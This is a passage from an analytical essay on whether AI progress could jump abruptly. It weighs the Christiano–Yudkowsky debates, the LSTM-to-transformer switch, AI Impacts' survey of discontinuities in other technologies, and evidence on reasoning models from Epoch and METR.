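The faster a field is already improving, the less time a jump of a given size saves, as the argument over EfficientZero shows. EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Christiano's guesses for the two previous years average out to a 2.8-fold gain per year. At that rate, if Gwern's estimate of a fourfold gain for EfficientZero is right, the program delivered a year and four months of progress in a year. A tenfold gain would have put it about fourteen months ahead of schedule.

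According to Christiano, the earlier record belonged to a program from a much smaller academic team, not to MuZero, which DeepMind had never optimised for so little play. The academic program was better at predicting what the game would do next but lacked MuZero's search. EfficientZero combined the better prediction with the search. Of the 27 games, Christiano counted 8 in which the gain was both large and clearly faster than before. Beth Barnes, another participant, was puzzled that DeepMind had not already tried the central idea, because people had been discussing it since about 2018.

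Christiano said he would have given a result of this sort a probability of at least 10%, and that Yudkowsky couldn't win the argument by citing isolated 10% events without also counting the far more common cases of modest progress. Yudkowsky replied that if Christiano could set aside Atari because nobody made money from it, he should also set aside most of the smooth graphs that seemed to favour him, since few of those benchmarks had made money either.

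The exchange identified an assumption that Christiano's view depends on. Yudkowsky asked whether the research that leads to world-changing AI had to come from the mainstream rather than some odd corner of the field. Christiano agreed that he was assuming something like that. He expected any such research to have had more work behind it than language models had in 2021, and he thought learning Atari games from little play was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He said he would be truly surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making RL work for robots.

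Ngo pressed Christiano on why DeepMind had left such an obvious improvement to others, when it had spent years on Atari and believed that learning from less experience was on the path to AGI. Christiano thought it about 50% likely that DeepMind found this version of the problem uninteresting. If so, the case is weak evidence about important problems. If not, a rich laboratory overlooked a large gain in research it considered central, and a successor to language models could come from the same kind of oversight.

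### From the LSTM to the transformer

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the closest precedent within language modelling, and people disagree about the size of its effect by a factor of hundreds. In September 2021 Christiano said it was not an example of a jump, because he thought its effect was not that big. He added that he would be surprised by an idea that made a method scale when it hadn't before, which is what Gwern thought the transformer had done.

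Gwern pointed out that hardly anyone had ever built an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters. He cited measurements by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in which larger LSTMs floundered while transformers kept improving. He also cited a study of speech models in which error fell with compute to the power 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs. By his calculation, that difference gives a more than sixfold saving in compute for transformers when the compute budget rises 36,400-fold. He considered this a lower bound because the speech task was too easy to show the full gap.

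Gwern argued that without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a giant LSTM, seen disappointing results, and stopped. Language modelling would then have stalled until someone had a new idea or compute became far cheaper. Christiano answered that nobody can observe what researchers would have done. By 2017 they were already combining LSTMs with attention, the mechanism at the heart of the transformer, which lets a network look back at any earlier word. His view gained some support in 2024, when a team that included Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, scaled a redesigned LSTM to 1.3 billion parameters and found it competitive with transformers. However, that team could draw on seven years of lessons from transformers, so its success doesn't show that researchers without them would have progressed as quickly.

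Christiano also looked at the original transformer paper, which tested the network on translation. He read its figures as showing a reduction in training compute of around 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French, and accepted that gains of this size were evidence against his view. Someone who later reworked the same figures got reductions ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on which systems they compared.

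In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and modern transformers of various sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much to match a fairly poor transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one. Extending the curves to the compute budgets typical of 2017 gave a ratio of about 77. By 2023 the transformer's advantage had grown to 352 times, even for one built and trained in the early style.

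They also undid four later refinements to the transformer and found that this made training less efficient by roughly the same factor at every scale. They estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, and that the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress in methods has been less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

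On these figures, the transformer can look like either an enormous break or a small one. Without it, improvements in method come to a factor of 9.5 in eleven years, or 23% a year. At that pace, a 77-fold gain would take about 21 years. But developers were also multiplying their training compute by about 4.1 every year. Compute and methods together gave about a fivefold gain each year, and on that trend a 77-fold gain equals 2.7 years of progress. The 21-year figure describes what happened to research ideas, while the 2.7-year figure is closer to what a user of the models would have noticed.

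The result also helps to explain why graphs of language-model performance don't show an abrupt change in 2017. Much of the transformer's advantage appeared only as compute budgets grew, and they grew steadily. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this steady growth may account for much of what looks like a regular supply of new ideas. On this reading, the change of method mattered a great deal, but its effect came gradually. An idea whose benefit grows with compute is also hard to spot, because it can look modest, or even harmful, in the small experiments researchers run first.

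All this rests on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million parameters, about a fifth of the size at which Gwern says LSTMs stall, so the experiments can't show whether LSTMs stall or only fall behind. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published guidance on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

Gwern and Christiano agreed more about the mechanism than about its importance. Christiano agreed that there would be a fast takeoff if AGI research were running at 10^30 operations of training compute with methods that flounder at 10^25, and a new idea then improved efficiency more than tenfold at the larger scale. He thought the transformer didn't fit this case because researchers found it before they had gone far beyond the scale at which LSTMs struggled.

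For comparison, GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Transformers have not floundered at that scale, since loss has kept falling in OpenAI's later models, so the first part of the condition does not hold today. Developers would also need a reason to use a hundred thousand times more compute while their method was not benefiting from it. Christiano mentioned another route, in which AGI research uses only a small part of the world's compute until a modest improvement makes rapid scaling worthwhile. He thought this unlikely near the end, because most of the possible scaling would already have happened.

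He also said in 2021 that in a few years he would be very surprised if a clever idea helped as much as a fourfold increase in compute. Magic's 2026 claim to have matched a leading open model with about a fiftieth of the compute appears to contradict that prediction. Magic may have combined many ideas, and the largest laboratories may already have had some of them. Still, the 50-fold gain could be discounted heavily for both reasons and remain above fourfold.

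### What the fields that jumped had in common

The table puts the jumps on one scale.

| Change of method | Years ahead of the earlier trend | Who had worked on the problem before |
|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero | About 10 | Individuals, pairs and university groups |
| Chess, AlphaZero | About 1 | Many programmers over decades |
| Chess, Stockfish's neural network | 1 to 2 | The same, plus a large volunteer project |
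| Images, AlexNet | 3 to 7 | Academic teams, in a contest two years old |
| Proteins, first AlphaFold | 2 or far more, since the trend was nearly flat | Many biologists, few deep-learning researchers |
| Atari, EfficientZero | About 0.3 if the gain was fourfold | A few small teams for two years |
| Language, transformer | About 2 | A growing field in companies and universities |

The size of the break can't be predicted from how radically the method changed. AlphaZero used the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, and in each game it replaced hand-built knowledge with self-play. In chess, it was about 100 Elo points stronger than the previous year's champion. In shogi, it won 90 games out of 100 and drew 2, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. In Go, the same family of programs beat top professionals a decade earlier than expected.

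Christiano would explain this by prior effort, and the order of the three games fits that reasonably well, but other explanations are possible. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which limits how far ahead a new program can appear, while draws are rare in shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues point out that Go also suits the type of network DeepMind used, because its rules are the same all over the board. Three games are too few to separate these causes. The protein contest also raises the possibility that prior effort only counts if it went into a method close to the winning one.

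Whether progress jumps also depends partly on how broad the measure is. A Go rating, or an error rate on one set of photographs, tracks a single skill, which one good idea can transform. A single idea is less likely to cause a jump in a broad average such as translation quality or a language model's loss. But chess ratings are as narrow as Go ratings and rose fairly smoothly, so a narrow measure makes a jump possible but not necessarily likely.

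Several of the jumps also came with a sudden increase in compute. Christiano expected these to become rarer as budgets rise. A hundredfold increase in spending is easy when it costs $1 million and hard when it costs $100 million, and he thought that at $10 billion people would do it only for the most important tasks. This is a good argument about language models, whose developers already spend close to what they can raise, but it is weaker for a new method that starts on a small budget. DeepMind's work on Go used 5,000 chips that its parent company had developed for other purposes, so it did not need a Go industry to pay for them. A laboratory that discovered a rival to the language model could also use chips developed for other purposes, and far more of them are now available.

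## How often technologies jump, and whether that rate applies to AI

AI's methods have changed too few times to give a reliable rate of jumps, so both sides have looked at technology in general, where some records go back centuries. If jumps are common there, a new AI paradigm could easily bring one, but if they are rare, anyone who forecasts one needs a reason specific to AI.

### The AI Impacts survey

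AI Impacts spent about five years collecting cases. Its researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered readers a bounty and searched online for abrupt-looking graphs, which gave them around ninety candidates. For each one they pursued, they looked for a measure with historical data. Many measures are possible for a single technology. For the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, their list includes the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injured workers. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

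For each new record, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress by choosing a starting point for the current trend and averaging the progress from there to the previous record. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed, they might compare a record from 1992 with the rate of progress since 1967. They then converted each new gain into years of progress at the earlier rate. They called a jump robust if it broke clearly from a well-established trend, because a stray point in sparse or noisy data is weak evidence of a jump.

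*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that ten events produced robust jumps in at least one of 37 trends, each worth at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Five more events produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the records were too unclear for this to mean much.

Some of the ten jumps did not matter much. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The size of its lead is also debatable. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used Royal Navy warships, whose size was growing faster than exponentially. On a curve that allows for this, the lead shrinks to between 11 and 13 years.

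Jumps of all kinds, including the doubtful ones, were much more common in single features of products, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire. Grace counts 4.6 jumps per trend for these features and 0.7 for everything else. This pattern fits Christiano's expectation that one feature of an AI may improve abruptly while its overall usefulness rises more steadily.

### Explosives, ocean crossings and superconductors

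Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) equates this jump to around 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend. That figure fits only an exponential trend, since a linear trend through the same rough numbers would give about three million years.

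Grace suggests several reasons for the leap. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and by the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, they were already worth an enormous effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so the first bomb could not be very small. A late discovery in AI could share some of these features, particularly if laboratories already had the money and chips to exploit it.

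AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar with the arrival of nuclear weapons, though it calls the evidence weak. That measure leaves out much of what made the bomb important, since a single aircraft could now destroy a city. A gradualist can say that buyers care about explosive power per dollar, but a measure of AI's value for money could also leave out something important.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner and 351 years ahead of the earlier trend in crossing speed. The Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909, so with enough range to cross the ocean it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes could not compete until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they had been improving faster than ships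 for sixteen years.

The same pattern appeared with missiles in 1957. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the fastest earlier crossing in AI Impacts' record, by aircraft, was at 288 knots. The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, therefore had to beat the record by a wide margin, and it did so by about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this. Customers could see a similar jump from a new AI method if it improved faster than language models but could do no paid work until it reached some minimum level of ability, even though the few people measuring it would have seen steady progress.

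Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Before 1986, the record high temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. Then researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin, 26 years ahead of the trend. A year later, a related ceramic worked at more than 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead. After that, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. As in Go, the first product of the new approach looked fairly modest, and the big jump came soon after.

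Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect progress to stay fast afterward rather than return to its old rate.

### A loose upper bound

About 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' survey contained at least one large, robust jump. The share among all technological trends is probably much lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that people suggest 12 of those 20 for the survey but only 26 of the other 980. Large jumps would then appear in 32% of the 38 suggested trends, instead of the true 2%. Nobody knows how strong the selection was, so AI Impacts offers its figure only as a loose upper bound.

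The estimated rate could also be too low, because the researchers followed some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. Grace also came to think that jumps were more common than expected, partly because the project kept finding them where nobody had been looking. In an earlier analysis of AGI, written when it had verified only about five cases, AI Impacts had called the base rate extremely low.

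The rate also depends on how it is measured. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, and about 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. But these jumps made up 14% of all the progress in an average trend, because each one is so large. Suppose 99 steps raise a measure by one point each and another raises it by 16. Only 1% of the steps are jumps, but a milestone placed at random has a 14% chance of falling within the big one. Human-level AI is such a milestone, so an estimate of the chance that a jump will carry AI past it should start nearer 14% than 0.1%, and then be reduced to account for how AI Impacts chose its trends.

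Years of earlier progress are also an awkward unit for measuring jumps in a field that improves as fast as AI. For each event, the table therefore shows the multiple by which it beat the earlier record as the time task length would take to grow by that much on METR's trend.

| Event | Size of the leap | Years ahead of the old trend | Time for AI task length to grow as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About 2,250-fold | About 7,000 | 3.3 years |
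| Intercontinental missile | About 35-fold | About 500 | 1.5 years |
| *Great Eastern* | About 5-fold | About 400 | 8 months |
| Transatlantic flight | About 4-fold | 351 | 7 months |
| Ceramic superconductor | About 3-fold | 140 | 6 months |

The last column shows that most of these famous jumps were large, when measured in years of earlier progress, mainly because the earlier trends were slow. A jump of the same proportions in AI would be far less remarkable by the survey's standard, and perhaps more likely. The column is not a forecast, though, because a fourfold gain in speed is not equivalent to a fourfold gain in task length.

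### Counting whole technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere took 50 technologies, including candles, condoms, radar and roller coasters, from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology and read about each to judge whether it had ever jumped ahead. Sempere concluded that 19 plausibly had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a possible jump that was big.

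The sample is less biased than AI Impacts' but also less precise. Sempere counted jumps for which there were no figures, and admitted that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. He guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for being large and robust, which gave 4 technologies in 50, or roughly 10%. He raised this to about 30% for AI, but called the adjustment unprincipled.

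AI Impacts replied that its 32% was the share of promising candidates that survived a detailed check, whereas Sempere had estimated how many technologies were promising in the first place. Eight of Sempere's technologies overlapped with its research, and it had found large, robust jumps in three. But a field such as robotics contains many separate technologies, and a jump in any of them counts as a jump for the field. If a field has 20 independent trends, each with a 2% chance of a large jump, the chance of at least one is 33%.

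According to the reply, AI might be more like one of these broad fields, in which case the higher rate would apply. But many jumps in AI would be harmless. An AI that suddenly became much better at diagnosing cancer would worry people less than one that suddenly became much better at predicting geopolitics. Sempere then compared the broad and narrow technologies in the sample and found big jumps in 24% of each. Broad fields had more medium-sized jumps, which partly supports AI Impacts' explanation, but 50 cases are too few to settle the question.

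In a later discussion, one critic accepted a 24% chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but noted that the dispute about AI concerns a jump around human level. If such a jump is equally likely at any time over a century, the chance of one in a given five-year period is a little over 1%. This lower figure assumes that a jump is no more likely around the arrival of human-level AI than at any other time. Someone who thinks a new paradigm will produce human-level AI has no reason to accept that assumption, because the paradigm would then cause both the jump and the arrival of human-level AI.

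### When one technology replaces another

Neither collection isolates cases where one technology replaced another built on a different principle, which is the event that matters most here. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) comes closer. It covers all 36 technologies, each based on a different principle, that firms had ever sold in seven markets, including lighting, computer memory and painkillers. Under its definition, an LED is a new technology, but an old light bulb with a better filament is not. This is close to the distinction between a new paradigm and an improvement within an existing one.

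Nineteen of the 36 technologies beat the leading technology when they first went on sale, judged on the main measure of performance, such as light per watt or dots per square inch. The other 17 did worse, and only six of them later overtook the leading technology. Each technology went long periods without improving, then improved in spurts. Gas-discharge lamps, for instance, fell behind arc lamps during a long stagnation and regained the lead with a large improvement after almost twenty years.

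The 19 out of 36 includes every new technology that started ahead of the old one, whether by 2% or by a factor of fifty, so it is not the rate of jumps. Sood and Tellis do not convert these leads into years of earlier progress. They also count from the first sale, which leaves out technologies that never reached the market and any years when a worse prototype existed only in a laboratory. Still, their finding that about half of new technologies start ahead is evidence against assuming that a new paradigm must reach customers in an inferior form.

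The new technologies look weaker when cost is included, since nearly nine in ten were at first more expensive than the leading technology. When Sood and Tellis repeated the analysis for printers using resolution per dollar, only one of five started ahead. This supports Christiano's expectation that the first general AI will be expensive or clumsy, at least if buyers have to pay what it costs to run.

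The transistor is an example of a replacement that hardly disturbed a broad trend. Sempere listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, as a possible big jump. A commenter pointed to data from the economist William Nordhaus in which the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and engineers needed years to realise the MOSFET's advantages.

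### Ship sizes and undiscovered algorithms

In the 2021 conversations, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why the frequency of jumps in other technologies should matter for AI. Suppose there is an algorithm, unlike current ones, that people could find and that can reason about science as well as a person without a great deal of compute. Bensinger saw no reason why a world with such an algorithm should also have more abrupt changes in ship sizes or bridge lengths.

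He suggested one possible connection himself. If the world's principles were easy to grasp and exploit, we should see huge breakthroughs in many fields, so their rarity outside AI is some evidence that intelligence has no easy trick either. Ngo agreed, though less strongly than he thought Christiano would, and added that other technologies also show how competitive innovation is.

Carl Shulman answered that the technologies people have explored, including computer science, show that useful ideas are not very "lumpy". When thousands or millions of people contribute, their discoveries average out into fairly regular progress. An algorithm may exist without anyone jumping straight to its best version, and the history of technology is evidence about how people find things. That history is informative about AI only if the undiscovered ideas resemble those already found and enough people are looking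 in the right area. AI Impacts did not test whether effort makes progress smoother, and Grace lists this as an open question.

Shulman thought that AI improving its own software and hardware could produce wildly accelerating progress. But he doubted that a massive leap in algorithms would happen just as this began, which he called a "separate, additional miracle". He accepted that a field is more likely to pass a given milestone in a period when technology is unusually favorable, such as the switch to graphics chips that made AlexNet possible, than in an ordinary period. He still thought most milestones fall outside such favorable periods.

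The two events are separate only if the acceleration can begin without the leap. If AI needs a new algorithm before it can do much research, one discovery produces both, and it is no coincidence that they happen together. Developments since 2021 favour Shulman's view, since language models began to help with AI research without any replacement for the transformer. But that help also makes a leap more likely in any given year. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a large jump during a three-year acceleration is 0.3%. If AI makes research ten times faster, those three years produce thirty years of discoveries, and the chance rises to about 3%. Sempere had also noted that his rates might apply only while people do the research.

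Yudkowsky rejected the whole comparison. He said he discussed bridges and atomic weapons only because Christiano and Shulman seemed to find them relevant. He imagined the two of them at the dawn of humanity, studying how high various species fly to estimate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere. In his view, human intelligence arose in one species rather than as the climax of a trend across the rest of nature, and AGI will similarly be an event with its own causes. The Wright Flyer flew when earlier machines didn't, and people before it could not have got far in predicting it from the history of travel.

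Cotra replied that the survey assumes very little similarity between AI and bridges. It measures how often somebody finds an innovation that greatly improves something all at once when people are putting a lot of resources into improving it. She thought Yudkowsky's real answer was that researchers are not all working towards AGI the way engineers work towards longer bridges. If so, the important question is how much work goes into the approach that eventually succeeds, and even a perfect survey of other technologies could not answer it.

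The survey also does not cover the kind of event Yudkowsky had in mind. AI Impacts excludes first appearances, because any measure that starts at zero makes an infinite jump when it first rises above zero. The first powered flight therefore does not count, and aeroplanes enter the record of Atlantic crossings only in 1919. AI Impacts argues that an invention that mattered at once would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is reasonable for economic effects, but less reassuring about an AI that could do something dangerous before anyone had earned much from it.

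Rejecting the comparison removes one reason to think a jump unlikely, but it does not make a jump likely. Yudkowsky still needs evidence that intelligence is unusual. One possible argument is that a single, simple algorithm underlies intelligence, so researchers could find most of it in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It would change its mind if intelligence turned out to be exceptionally simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions tended to cause jumps that its search had missed.

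The participants also looked for an observation that would favour one side. Yudkowsky proposed a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, because he thought AI could produce one well before it transformed the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. On those figures, a proof before such growth would favour Yudkowsky's view by almost three to one. But Yudkowsky warned that the problem might suit machine learning unusually well. A proof can also come early without any jump in the abilities that led to it.

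## What happened when reinforcement learning was added to language models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Other laboratories released their own within months. No earlier change of method in AI has such detailed records from before and after, so this one comes closest to a live test of whether smooth progress carries over to a new paradigm.

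### Training on answers a program can check

In this kind of RL, a model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, writing out its reasoning each time. A checker gives each attempt a reward, and the training program subtracts the average reward for that problem. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Gradient descent then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

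If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero, so the method depends on pretraining to produce a model that already succeeds sometimes.

The first reasoning models used little compute for reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then raised its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A laboratory that starts at 3.75% can increase its RL compute 27-fold before RL uses as much as pretraining. If total training compute grows about fourfold a year, as it did in the decade to 2023, a 27-fold increase normally takes more than two years. So if extra RL compute could cause a jump in capabilities, one was more likely than usual in 2024 and 2025.

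### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 of them, and the website Globaia now counts more than fifty. Models of different generations rarely take the same tests, because old models score close to zero on new benchmarks and new models get almost everything right on old ones. Epoch AI gets round this with a technique from exam design, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In the version that Epoch AI describes for a companion index of mathematics, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

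1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model succeeds 12% of the time when it is two units below the question's difficulty, 50% when it is level with it, and 88% when it is two units above. Two models that have not been tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

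Epoch AI publishes separate trend lines for the earlier models, which gained 6 points a year, and for reasoning models, which have gained 14 a year. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the earlier models' line was at about 132.6 and the reasoning models' line was at about 137.3. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. It is not much bigger than the ordinary scatter of models around the trend, since the 90% interval for a new model ran from four points below the upper line to three above it.

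The change of slope had a much larger effect than the initial jump. If the old line had continued to November 2026, the record would have been about 146. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. That is more than four years ahead of the old line, and the initial jump accounts for less than one of those years.

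Fable 5.2 beat the previous high, 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by five points, or about four months of progress at the newer rate of 14 points a year. The trend that Epoch AI had fitted to records up to June predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2's score was at the upper edge of that interval, so it was only just consistent with a smooth continuation. The record in June had been 162.5, so the five months since then had brought about ten months of progress at the newer rate. More models are needed to tell whether the rate had changed again or the faster gains were due to chance.

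RL may not be the only cause of the acceleration of 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated it to April of that year, five months before o1-preview, and estimated rates of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. That analysis looked for a single sharp break, and Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more continuous. Progress also sped up among models without long reasoning. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the record was only 126.5. Over the following year, the record among models without long reasoning rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6, so their average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a fast one.

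Progress seems to have been speeding up before OpenAI released a reasoning model, although ten record-setting models are weak evidence and GPT-4's score could be off by four or five points. The cause may have been heavier use of RL in ordinary chat models. In that case, RL would still be responsible for the acceleration, but September 2024 would be the wrong date for the test.

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so it is unclear whether progress sped up abruptly in 2024 or had been accelerating gradually since before then.

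A fourth measure, WeirdML, tests how well models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed RL at this kind of work, but it had only a year of data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Training aimed at one would tend to raise the others, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

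### Time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has each model attempt the same ones. A model's success rate falls as the human time gets longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50%. In March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour, METR reported that horizons were doubling roughly every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is 10-fold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

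The change came in stages. The first three rows of the table are estimates from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025).

| Period | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Historical average | About 210 days |
| 2024 | About 185 days |
| 2025, to August | About 135 days |
| METR's figure of November 2026 | About 110 days |

Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for a jump in 2025. If laboratories scaled up RL greatly and got large training runs to work, models might have reached eight-hour horizons by August, which would have meant three doublings in five months and put them sixteen months ahead of the old trend. The laboratories did scale up RL, and they completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but progress was only around 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. This is stronger evidence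 for smooth progress than a smooth curve chosen in hindsight, because there was good reason beforehand to think a jump might happen.

The trend in these figures is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. METR originally treated the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount would not change the trend, but one that grows with the length of the task would. For example, METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler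 lacked the data to test for that.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion in results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models had passed this range by March 2025, so the distortion can't explain the faster doubling since then. If anything, it made earlier progress look faster than it was, and the true acceleration is larger.

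Measurements of long time horizons were noisy enough that they could conceal a jump. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the year-end forecast to more than 100. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. The interval was so wide because METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The November figure of 27 hours, on harder tasks, is closer to Cotra's first forecast than to the second, though the two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable.

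Gains have been less impressive on work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. But in about a year, newer models have moved from clearly below METR's standard for such designs to borderline above it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Capabilities Index. The change of slope is therefore well supported for checkable work, but nobody yet knows whether progress on other work has sped up as much.

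### Whether RL follows predictable curves

One reason to expect jumps from RL was that rewards might come too rarely for steady learning. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on how RL for language models behaves as compute grows. They describe the share *R* of unseen problems that a model solves after *C* GPU-hours of RL as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the share at the start, A is a ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the gain arrives. Against the logarithm of compute, this gives an S-shaped curve. Take a model that starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with C_mid at 5,000 hours and B at 1. It reaches 0.41 after 5,000 hours, 0.57 after 50,000 and 0.61 after 500,000. The first tenfold increase adds 0.17 and the second only 0.03.

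Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed it closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. The fits left out roughly the first 1,500 hours. After that, this kind of RL improves about as steadily as pretraining does if the recipe is good. With a poor recipe it can break down, and some of the variants they tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 hours.

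Changing the recipe has less predictable effects. Recipes have different performance ceilings, and some that lead at small compute budgets fall behind at large ones. In one case, a numerical fix raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model had been calculating slightly different probabilities, and more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer removed most of the mismatch. According to the fitted curve, no amount of extra compute would have taken the old recipe past 0.52, so the gain can't be meaningfully expressed as years of progress at the old rate. This is a small example of what Soares expects on a large scale, where a redesigned system follows a better curve. A gradualist can fairly point out that the gain was only nine percentage points on one set of mathematics problems.

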